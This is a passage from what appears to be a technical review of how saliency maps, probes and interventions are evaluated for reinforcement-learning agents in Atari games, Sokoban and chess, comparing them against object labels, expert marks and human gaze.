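The windows overlap, so a cell's content comes from a wider area than the cell covers. In Mott and colleagues' agent, the convolutional layers give each cell a window of 20 by 20 pixels. The memory layer after them combines each cell with its eight neighbours, which widens the window to 36 by 36, or 1,296 pixels for a cell that covers only 64. This layer also uses the neighbours' contents from the previous step, so information can spread one cell further at each step. The ball's position may therefore be stored in a cell that doesn't cover the ball.

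Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, draw the whole window instead of the cell. They insert a small module after the last convolutional layer of a standard network, where the grid is seven by seven. The module computes a number $x$ for each cell, converts it into a weight with the SoftPlus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, and multiplies the cell's contents by the weight. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because forcing them to lowered the average score in several games, for example from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man. Calculating an object's share therefore requires dividing its weight by the total.

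The program maps the weights back to pixels by adding each weight to every pixel in its 36-by-36 window, which is a transposed convolution with a kernel of ones. This puts every window in the right place, but up to 25 windows overlap near the middle of the frame and only one covers each corner. If all cells had the same weight, some central pixels would be 25 times as bright as the corners, which favours a ball in mid-screen over a score at the edge. Dividing each pixel's value by the number of windows that cover it would remove this bias.

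Even the full window may be too small. The parameter counts that Nikulin and colleagues report are consistent with a module that has two 3-by-3 convolutions. If so, each attention weight depends on a 5-by-5 block of cells, which spans up to 68 of the image's 84 pixels across.

Nikulin and colleagues also built a "Dense" version with smaller windows, which gave much sharper maps but usually played worse. It scored 866 in BeamRider and 532 in Breakout, while the ordinary "Sparse" version scored 6,634 and 624. Part of the loss came from summing the contents of all cells after the attention step, which discards their positions. The Dense version needed this summing to fit into memory, and adding it to the Sparse version cut the BeamRider score to 3,356. The sharper maps therefore explain a different agent from the Sparse one. The researchers compared their maps with human eye movements, not with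 object labels.

Pham and Cangelosi avoid the overlap by making each window as wide as the step to the next ($L = S$). The shift $D$ is then zero everywhere, and each cell contains information only from its own pixels. Overlapping convolutions come after the attention layer, where they can't blur the map. Across 57 games, the agent played about as well as one with ordinary convolutions and attention.

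This should make the map much easier to score, though a ball smaller than a cell still can't be located exactly. Each cell also combines all four stacked frames, so the map shows a trail behind a moving ball. The right label is therefore the union of the ball's masks from those four frames. Pham and Cangelosi judged their maps by eye and called them accurate in all 57 games. Measuring the distance from each bright patch to the nearest OCAtari label would have tested that claim.

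### Reading positions with a probe

An attention map shows which regions the network draws on, but not what it stores about them. Researchers use probes to test what a network stores, such as the ball's row. They run the trained network on many frames, record its internal activity for each frame as a list of numbers $h$, and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the ball's row from $h$. The object labels supply the correct rows, and the network doesn't change. Most probes are linear, so they only compute weighted sums of the numbers in $h$ and can't do much computation of their own.

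Anand and colleagues built AtariARI for this kind of test. They probed networks that turn a frame into 256 numbers, with 35,000 frames for training each probe and 10,000 for testing it. Most of the networks learned from screens alone. The best of these, called ST-DIM, learned to recognise which patches of two frames came from successive moments. For comparison, Anand and colleagues also probed an untrained network and one trained directly on the labels. The table gives average F1 scores over 22 games:

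| Kind of variable | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Trained on the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Agent's position | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, lives and displays | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Small objects were the hardest to read out, even for the network trained on the labels. Networks that learn by reconstructing the image did especially badly on them, probably because a few wrong pixels hardly affect their training. Scores also varied widely between games, with ST-DIM averaging 0.96 in Bowling, 0.81 in Pong and 0.36 in River Raid.

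The scoring is stricter than it looks because each probe chooses among 256 possible byte values, and a ball position that is off by one counts as wrong.

In Boxing, a network trained to match successive frames can do so by using the on-screen clock, without encoding the objects. For one such network, CPC, the probe scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.04 on the opponent's vertical position.

None of these networks chose actions, so the benchmark doesn't show what a game-playing agent stores. It is also unclear whether a better probe score leads to better play. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the two across models in four games and found a statistically insignificant rank correlation of 0.53. For probes that predicted the reward instead, the correlation was 0.78.

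The untrained network averaged 0.44 over all games, more than three times the average from guessing. Random convolutions respond differently when an object moves, so a probe can learn to read the object's position. The untrained network scored only 0.17 in Pong, but *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) describes five Pong agents that won by 16 to 20 points even though their convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. They needed at least 8.9 times as much training as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. The two random networks weren't identical, but the comparison suggests that later layers can use information that a linear probe reads poorly.

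### Recent probes and features

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used AtariARI's labels on two world models, networks that learn to simulate a game so that an agent can practise in the simulation. The probes predict a number instead of choosing a byte value, and the score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. These are the linear probes' results for Breakout:

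| Input to the probe | Ball's column | Ball's row | Paddle's column | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score don't show that the models learned anything, because a probe on the raw pixels does equally well. The results for the ball are informative, but an $R^2$ of 0.85 would still mean a typical error of about 16 pixels, eight times the ball's width, if the ball were equally likely to be anywhere across the 144-pixel playing field.

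A probe finds only what somebody has labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It rewrites the network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, and researchers then compare those features with labels. Board games suit this method because the rules define every label exactly. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied it to models of chess and Othello.

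In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets by a hidden rule. They labelled each decision with the shape and the bucket that the agent chose. For each label, they kept the features for which the label was correct in at least 80% of the decisions where the feature was active. At least one of these features was active in 78.5% of the decisions with a given shape and in all of those with a given bucket.

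The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because when any of a bucket's features was active, the label was correct only 51.3% of the time. The features were right on the same decisions but wrong on different ones. For example, if five features are all active on the same 80 correct decisions and each is also active on 20 different wrong ones, each is right 80% of the time. But at least one is active in 180 cases, and only 80 of those (44%) are correct. The training also rewarded features that helped to predict the agent's action, and the bucket is part of that action. Tan and colleagues matched features with labels but didn't change any feature to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

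### Readable but not used

A probe may be able to decode an object's position from a network's activity even if that position doesn't affect the agent's action. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, $h_1$ for the ball's height relative to the paddle and $h_2$ for the displayed score, and the output for "up" is $2h_1$. A probe can decode the score perfectly from $h_2$, but changing $h_2$ doesn't change the action. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this gap between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method. In the tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could accurately decode properties that the networks' tasks didn't require.

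*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in a picture. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the patches containing objects, but changing those patches did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing these patches did affect the answer, even though probes read the count from them poorly.

A probe may also decode the position of a different object from the intended one. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that trained agents use this paddle to estimate the ball's height. A probe for the ball's row could therefore succeed on a network that stores only the paddle's row. Testing the probe on frames where the two rows differ would reveal this. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives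 a similar example from robotics, in which a probe for the height of "the target object" may have learned only the height of a red mug, because the mug was always the target.

### Changing what the network stores

To find out whether a network uses a position, researchers can erase or change it inside the network and observe the behaviour. Suppose the activity is $h = (10, 5)$ and a probe with weights $w = (3, 4)$ reads the ball's row as $3 \times 10 + 4 \times 5 = 50$. Two simple edits are

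$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w = (4, -3) \qquad h_{\text{moved}} = h + \frac{10}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w = (11.2, 6.6)$$

The probe now reads 0 after the erasure, wherever the ball is, and 60 after the shift, as if the ball were ten rows lower. If the agent uses this information, erasing it should make the agent play worse, and shifting it should make the paddle move down more often.

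*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced an erasure-based test for language models and found that high probe accuracy didn't mean the model used the information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four conditions for concluding that a model uses the information. The information has to be readable, removing it has to reduce performance, the drop has to be larger than the drop from removing an equal amount of random information, and putting it back has to restore performance.

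Comparing with random information matters because almost any large change will disturb a network. Zhang shifted the activity of IRIS along the probes' directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang took this as confirmation that the model uses the positions, but reported no shifts in random directions, which might have had the same effect. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

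*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence about an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's internal grid has one cell for each of the board's 64 squares, so it is easy to match cells to squares. Probes used each cell to predict whether the agent would later step onto the matching square, from which direction it would do so, and in which direction it would push a box off that square. The labels came from the agent's later actions.

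They then added the probes' weights to the activity of selected cells, to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. As a control, they did the same with random weights of similar size. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind:

| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
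| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits made the agent take a longer route in about 30% of cases, which would have looked like modest success without a comparison. Edits based on the probes worked far more often and made the agent take the specific route that Bush and colleagues had chosen in advance, so the agent very probably uses the information the probes detect.

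A negative result is harder to interpret, because a network may store the ball's position in several places. *The Objective Decides* (2026) points out that changing one copy leaves the others intact, so the test underestimates how much the network uses the position. Erasure can also remove too little, or remove other information as well. A positive result can mislead too, because an edit may affect the output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines this problem.

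These tests are needed because how often a feature is active does not show how much the agent's performance depends on it. *Prism* (2026) divided a Go agent's situations into concepts and replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a given concept was active. Doing this for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of situations, lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, while doing it for another concept, active in only 15.4%, lowered it by 48.2 points.

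## People as the reference: expert marks, drawn masks and gaze

An object label shows where a ghost is but doesn't show whether a good player should care about it. To get that judgement from people, several researchers have drawn masks over the parts of a picture that matter, asked chess experts to mark the important pieces, or tracked players' eyes. The masks and marks label relevance directly, while gaze recordings show only where a person looked.

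### Masks of the "true" features

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, put a second network, SSINet, in front of a trained agent. For each picture $s_i$, SSINet produces a mask $m_i$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the picture by the mask darkens whatever the mask leaves out. Training minimises

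$$L = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(m_i \odot s_i) - \pi(s_i)\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m_i \rVert_1$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the agent's action and the last term adds up the mask's values. The first term keeps the agent's behaviour the same when it sees the masked picture, and the second keeps the mask small. A larger $\alpha$ gives a smaller mask.

Shi and colleagues graded the masks in Duckietown, a simulator in which a small self-driving car follows a road. They hand-labelled the line along the road's right edge and the dashed line down its centre as "true" features, and treated the rest of the picture as "true" background. Their stated reasons are that the agent's reward depends on staying in the middle of the right lane, which lies between these lines, and that human drivers use the same lines. These are good reasons to think the agent should use the lines, but they don't come from observing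 the agent.

They then compute two rates. The feature overlapping rate (FOR) is the fraction of the "true" feature pixels that the mask keeps, and the background elimination rate (BER) is the fraction of the background pixels that it removes:

$$\text{FOR} = \frac{|M \cap F|}{|F|} \qquad \text{BER} = \frac{|B| - |B \cap M|}{|B|}$$

$M$, $F$ and $B$ are the pixels in the mask, the features and the background. Take a tiny picture of 100 pixels, 20 of them on the lines:

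| Mask | Line pixels kept | Background pixels kept | FOR | BER | FOR × BER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Most of the lines, some background | 15 | 8 | 75% | 90% | 0.675 |
| Inner half of each line | 10 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

FOR is pixel-level recall. When the object is small, a high BER is easier to achieve than high precision. In an Atari frame of 33,600 pixels, a mask that keeps 3,360 pixels, including all 8 of the ball's, has a FOR of 100% and a BER of 90%, but a precision of only 0.2%.

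The third row of the table is also awkward. When Shi and colleagues raised $\alpha$, the masks narrowed to the inner sides of the two lines, which they considered the most important parts, but this narrowing worsens the FOR score.

They made several masks for the same agent by varying $\alpha$, and had the agent drive while seeing only the masked pictures. The next table shows how much of the variation in its return a straight line through each score accounts for ($R^2$):

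| Road | FOR | BER | FOR × BER | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 0.525 | 0.086 | 0.655 | 0.021 |
| Corner | 0.550 | 0.081 | 0.699 | 0.018 |
| U-turn | 0.367 | 0.006 | 0.760 | 0.148 |
| Zigzag | 0.271 | 0.017 | 0.504 | 0.161 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the agent drives well only if the mask keeps the lines and removes most of the background. This is better evidence than overlap alone, because darkening part of the picture is an intervention, and it changed how well the agent drove. But the result depends heavily on the choice of score, and the relationship almost disappears with F1. A mask that keeps the whole picture also gets the lowest possible product, even though the agent learned to drive with the whole picture.

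Shi and colleagues also compared agents trained with three algorithms. PPO agents drove best, and their masks left out most of the background. The masks for SAC and TD3, two other actor-critic algorithms, kept nearly all of the lines but also a lot of background. They attribute the worse driving to this background, and they may be right. But SSINet builds each mask from the agent's own image-processing layers, so a large mask could also mean that those layers made it hard to draw a small one.

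### Chess pieces marked by experts

Chess avoids most of the difficulties with location labels because each square holds one piece or none, so there are no blurred edges, overlaps or partly covered pixels. When a saliency map differs from a person's marks on a chess position, the difference is therefore about which pieces matter.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for playing that move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. The agent was Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations.

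All the saliency methods in the comparison remove one piece at a time and measure how Stockfish's values for the available moves change. Puri and colleagues wanted their own method, SARFA, to ignore pieces that affect all moves equally. It first converts the values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

The quantity $\Delta p$ is the drop in the chosen move's share when the piece is removed. $K$ is 1 if the other moves keep their values relative to one another and falls towards 0 as these relative values change. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, $2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$.

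Suppose there are three possible moves with values of 2, 1 and 1, and Stockfish plays the first:

| Piece removed | New values | Drop in the chosen move's value | SARFA saliency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0.59 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0.46 |

Losing the queen makes every move worse by the same amount, so the queen doesn't explain why Stockfish prefers the first move. A method that measures only the drop in value, such as object saliency, highlights the queen anyway.

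Puri and colleagues compared the maps with the experts' marks using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked piece has a higher saliency than a randomly chosen unmarked one. If the marked pieces have saliencies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and the unmarked ones have 0.5 and 0.1, the marked piece is higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. SARFA reached 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and outperformed both object saliency and the measure of Greydanus and colleagues. Its AUC was still 0.92 after Puri and colleagues removed a random unmarked piece from each position.

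Anyone repeating this evaluation should score only occupied squares. A method that works by removing pieces gives every empty square a saliency of zero, and counting those squares as correctly unmarked would raise the AUC even if the method couldn't tell which pieces matter. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can't show the importance of an empty square or an open file, although both often matter in chess. The AUC can't reveal this limitation because the experts also marked only pieces. SARFA also never removes a king, because the resulting position would be illegal. Even legal removals can change a position drastically, and *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) objects that it isn't obvious how to alter a chess position while staying close to the original.

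### Recording where players look

An eye tracker collects data while people play, whereas marking thousands of game frames by hand would take far too long. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded four amateur players for a total of 117 hours across 20 Atari games. The game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at 20 frames per second if the player held the key down. At the normal 60 frames per second, players often don't have time to look at everything they need to. In one example from Freeway, a player was looking at a red car when a pink one hit the chicken.

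The eye tracker's average error was 0.40 degrees of visual angle, about three rows or 1.4 columns of the game picture, which is enough to move a fixation off the ball in Breakout. Researchers usually also blur each fixation with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one degree, or about 3.6 columns by 7.4 rows. Even if a player looks at the exact centre of a ball two columns wide and four rows tall, only about 5% of the gaze map falls on the ball, so a saliency map that puts everything on the ball can't match it perfectly.

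Nikulin and colleagues used these recordings to score the attention layers built into their agents. They pooled the fixations from the eight game frames that make up one input and computed several scores, including normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) and shuffled AUC. NSS rescales the attention map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the fixated pixels, so chance level is 0. Shuffled AUC measures how often the map is brighter at a fixation from this frame than at one from another frame of the same game, so a map gains little by highlighting places where players look in most frames. Its chance level is 0.5.

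| Game | Sparse, NSS | Sparse, shuffled AUC | Dense, NSS | Dense, shuffled AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | 0.66 | −0.23 | 0.42 |

Several of these values are below chance, so Nikulin and colleagues are too generous when they write that all their models did better than random. They also write that none was a clear winner. The most instructive result is the Sparse version's on Enduro, a racing game, where its NSS is high but its shuffled AUC is barely above chance. The map is bright where players usually look but hardly follows their gaze from frame to frame, so a fixed bright patch on the road ahead might have done as well.

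### Agents' saliency during training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, asked whether agents' saliency becomes more like human gaze during training. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and computed blur maps at successive stages of training, using the same 100 frames per game. The frames came from a trained agent's play and had no recorded human gaze, so they trained a network on the Atari-HEAD recordings to predict where a person would look and used its predictions as the reference.

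The average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Beylier and colleagues describe this as a gradual convergence towards human gaze, but the final correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation between pixels. Part of the remaining mismatch comes from the gaze predictor, whose correlation with real gaze was 0.562 on held-out human games. Its accuracy on agents' games is unknown and probably lower, especially when an agent reaches situations a skilled player would avoid.

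Agents whose maps were more similar to gaze also tended to score higher. Across the training stages, the correlation between similarity and game score averaged 0.813. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other, although similarity to a map of moving pixels correlated with the score at only 0.404. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing finished agents trained with other algorithms, and found an average correlation of 0.631 over five games.

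They used a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because they didn't want to penalise agents for responding to things that people keep in mind without looking at them:

$$D = \sum_p Q_p \log \frac{Q_p}{P_p}$$

$Q_p$ is the gaze map and $P_p$ is the saliency map, each scaled to add up to 1. The measure counts only pixels where people look, but saliency elsewhere still raises $D$ because the scaling leaves a smaller share for those pixels. If people look only at the ball and an agent has all its saliency there, $D$ is 0. If the agent responds just as strongly to the oxygen bar, the ball's share falls to half and $D$ rises to 0.69.

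The agent in *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) sees only one patch of the screen at a time, chosen from a five-by-five grid, and has to decide both where to look and what to do. Its games never match the recorded ones, so Lorenz and colleagues too trained a gaze predictor on Atari-HEAD. When they added up where the agent looked over the early part of a game, the total resembled the human one fairly closely, but the order of its glances did not. In one Asterix scene, the agent looked at an empty area in the middle right of the screen while its own character was in the top left corner. They conclude that saliency maps alone are not enough to evaluate where an agent looks, because similar totals can hide very different behaviour.

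### From agreement to correctness

Grading a saliency map against any of these references assumes that people look at or mark the things their own decisions depend on, that the agent's decisions depend on the same things, and that a map matching the reference is therefore faithful to the agent.

Gaze contains some information about decisions. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy the players' actions, and adding predicted gaze improved accuracy by 7% on average. But people can look at something without using it, for example when an explosion catches their eye, and they often use things they aren't looking at. Players need to know where the figure they control is, but Guo and colleagues report that players rarely look at it, although some of the paper's example maps show gaze there.

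Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, measured this in all 20 games. They trained networks to predict players' actions, then hid everything more than about six degrees from the point of gaze. This reduced the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action by 35 to 44%, while removing the gaze maps reduced it by only 2 to 3%. In a Space Invaders example, the player was looking at the aliens but moved right because a shield blocked the shot. The networks given only the area around the gaze predicted that the player would fire.

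The comparison is uneven, because a circle of six degrees covers only about 9% of the screen, and Krauss and Yairi didn't test hiding just the centre. The information a network needs to predict an action may also differ from what the player used. Still, a gaze map would mark the shield as irrelevant in that scene, which is clearly wrong.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to pick out the parts of the screen needed to predict a human player's next action. Agents that saw only those parts scored about as well as agents that saw everything, and significantly better than agents that saw only the parts where people were likely to look. The network's maps may be a better reference than gaze, but nobody can check them against what the players had in mind, because no labels for that exist.

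Expert marks avoid the problem of peripheral vision, since an expert can mark a piece without staring at it. They can still differ from a faithful map, which should highlight the pieces the agent's choice depends on. In one position that Puri and colleagues discuss, removing a black pawn makes Stockfish rate another move more highly. They consider the pawn irrelevant to the move Stockfish played. But if removing it would make Stockfish switch moves, as in the numerical example above, the choice depends on the pawn and a faithful map should highlight it, though an expert explaining why the move works would probably leave it out.

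The assumption that agents and people depend on the same things is even weaker. People can look closely at only a small part of the screen at a time, whereas a network processes the whole image at once. Guo and colleagues found that agents trained to value distant rewards had more saliency on the oxygen bar in Seaquest. Oxygen is essential in that game, but people check the bar only now and then, so the agents' saliency maps became less like human gaze. Agents can also play well using cues that a person would ignore, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

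Even where agent and player rely on the same objects, a map can match gaze for other reasons. The untrained networks' maps already had a correlation of 0.170 with predicted gaze. A close match also doesn't mean that the agent is about to do the right thing. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agents' maps were more similar to gaze just before the agent lost a life than at other times. In one example, the map highlighted both Ms. Pac-Man and the ghost, where a person would also look, and the agent ran into the ghost. With a ghost that close, almost any reasonable map would highlight the same place.

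A low score for agreement with people is ambiguous, as is a high share of saliency on the background. Puri and colleagues grade saliency methods by their agreement with human experts, which assumes that the agent reasons like the experts. Guo and colleagues use agreement to compare agents with people, which assumes that the blur maps are faithful.

One can reply that an explanation is for people, so it should be one that people can follow. Puri and colleagues tested this by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with or without a saliency map:

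| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' measure | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Object saliency | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

The method that agreed best with the experts also helped players most. Players were less accurate with either of the other two maps than with no map, although the paper's text describes object saliency as marginally better than no map. Agreement with experts is therefore a sensible goal for teaching chess.

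But the players were solving puzzles, not predicting what Stockfish would do. A map drawn by the three experts would probably have helped them at least as much, even though it would contain no information about Stockfish. Someone who wants to know when an agent will fail needs a faithful map. If the agent relies on the displayed score, that map will look wrong to a person, and a developer who chooses saliency methods by their agreement with people is likely to reject the method that produced it.

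## Whether the agent uses the objects the map marks

A saliency map can match object labels, or people's judgement, without showing what the agent's decision depends on. Researchers who grade a map by how much of its saliency falls on the ball usually assume something like this:

1. The agent plays well.
2. Playing well requires using the ball.
3. A faithful map marks whatever the agent uses.
4. So a faithful map marks the ball.

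If the premises are true, a map that misses the ball is unfaithful. But marking the ball doesn't show that a map is faithful, since a simple edge detector would also mark it.

The game's score measures how well the agent plays over whole games, while a saliency map explains one decision. Just after a Pong agent has returned the ball, it hardly matters where its paddle goes, so a faithful map of those frames could leave out the ball even if the agent wins every game. It would be fairer to grade maps only on frames where the choice of action matters, such as those where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values.

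### A Pong agent that follows the other paddle

An agent can play Pong well while largely ignoring the ball, as Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents on OCAtari's object lists instead of pictures. A program computes relations from each list, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and the agent uses these to choose its action. The researchers then converted the trained network into a decision tree, which shows the comparisons behind each action. The Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles.

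The agent can rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the paddle follows the ball's height with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a 99.6% correlation. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent prefers the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. That explanation doesn't fit very well, since these agents get positions from the console's memory, which would normally hold the ball's position even when the game doesn't draw it.

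They also tested ordinary agents, which see the screen, in a version of Pong where the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. These agents scored about 16 in the normal game, but with the opponent hidden they did no better than random play (about −21).

So the agents need to see the opponent's paddle, but they may need the ball too. Removing the paddle could also have made the screen too unfamiliar for them to play. In another version, the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, which keeps the screen more familiar. Hiding the ball and leaving the opponent on the screen would be the most direct test, because an agent that relies only on the paddles would keep returning shots.

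An agent doesn't need the opponent's paddle to play well either. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list before training, the agent scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the agent that had the full list. It could also play against an invisible opponent. Two agents with almost the same score can therefore depend on different objects.

Suppose an agent goes only by the two paddles, and we compare a faithful map with one that outlines everything that moves:

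| Share of saliency | Faithful map | Map of everything that moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent's paddle | 50% | 30% |
| Agent's paddle | 40% | 30% |
| Ball | 0% | 30% |
| Background | 10% | 10% |

The faithful map gets the lowest possible score if we grade the maps by their saliency on the ball, but the maps tie at 90% if we count saliency on all objects. These numbers are invented, but the real maps of the PPO and DQN agents did highlight the ball and both paddles, much like the map on the right.

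Delfosse and colleagues conclude that such maps may not be faithful, but the maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, which the agents turned out to need. The mistake was to infer from three bright patches that the agent watches the ball and aims past the opponent. An agent that mostly copies the opponent could produce the same patches.

Greydanus and colleagues already suspected in 2018 that their Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent, and Atrey and colleagues quote them on this in their survey. But the maps from the 2018 study don't suggest that the agent was copying the opponent, because they highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached.

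Annotators can make similar mistakes in other games. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin is always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents avoided it and still headed for the end of the level. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there. Someone who knows the purpose of these games would wrongly label the coin and the joey as relevant to these agents.

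### What it means to use an object

A faithful map may not mark everything the agent uses, because an object can matter for one of the agent's outputs and not for another. Huber and colleagues found that most of their saliency methods frequently highlighted the displayed score in Ms. Pac-Man, while none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. The score helps predict how much reward the agent can still expect, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. Both kinds of map could be faithful, because SARFA explains the choice of action, while the other methods also reflect the value of the situation.

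Two objects can also stand in for each other. Suppose the output for "up" is the larger of two signals, one from the ball and one from the opponent's paddle, and both signals are 1. If we blur only one object, the other's signal keeps the output at 1, so the blurred object has no saliency. The output falls to 0 only when we blur both. A method that changes one spot at a time would miss both objects, although the agent can't play without at least one of them.

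Whether this map is faithful depends on the definition of "use". If using an object means that changing it alone would change the decision, the agent uses neither object and the map is correct. But under that definition, an agent can play well without using the ball, even if it would play badly if both objects were removed. The two heights are so closely correlated in Pong that a network could easily learn to behave this way.

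### Moving bricks, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested explanations by changing the game's state in ToyBox, which produces a properly drawn frame. A blur changes the pixels but not the state, and it creates images that the game would never draw. The researchers tried to make changes that preserve whatever the explanation is about, such as mirroring a scene, and warned against changes that alter more than intended, such as teleporting the player. They trained A2C agents on Breakout and Amidar and drew gradient, blur and object saliency maps.

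In Breakout, saliency was high around a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the ball and paddle were also moved to the far left along with the bricks. The saliency still didn't match the original.

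This is good evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels. It is weaker evidence against aiming, because the experiment measured saliency on the tunnel, not where the agent hit the ball. An agent that always digs on the right might aim at tunnels there without being able to use one on the left.

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent used it as a guide to where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the reward and the saliency on the score for 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both relative to the unaltered game:

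| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| New random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Same number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early. The resets and random numbers clearly made it play worse. The saliency on the score hardly changed. Even the largest correlation explained only about 8% of the variation, so saliency was a poor guide to how much harm a change would do.

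The paper's text describes all but one of the object saliency correlations as insignificant, but the p-values in its appendix indicate that all but one are significant. The exception is the fixed score, which has a correlation of 0.041 and a p-value of 0.20, while the other p-values are all 0.001 or lower. I wouldn't read much into either version, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent. Accumulated reward changes little from one step to the next, so the steps are far from independent. The researchers also kept the last reward and set the saliency to zero after an early death, which can produce a positive correlation by itself.

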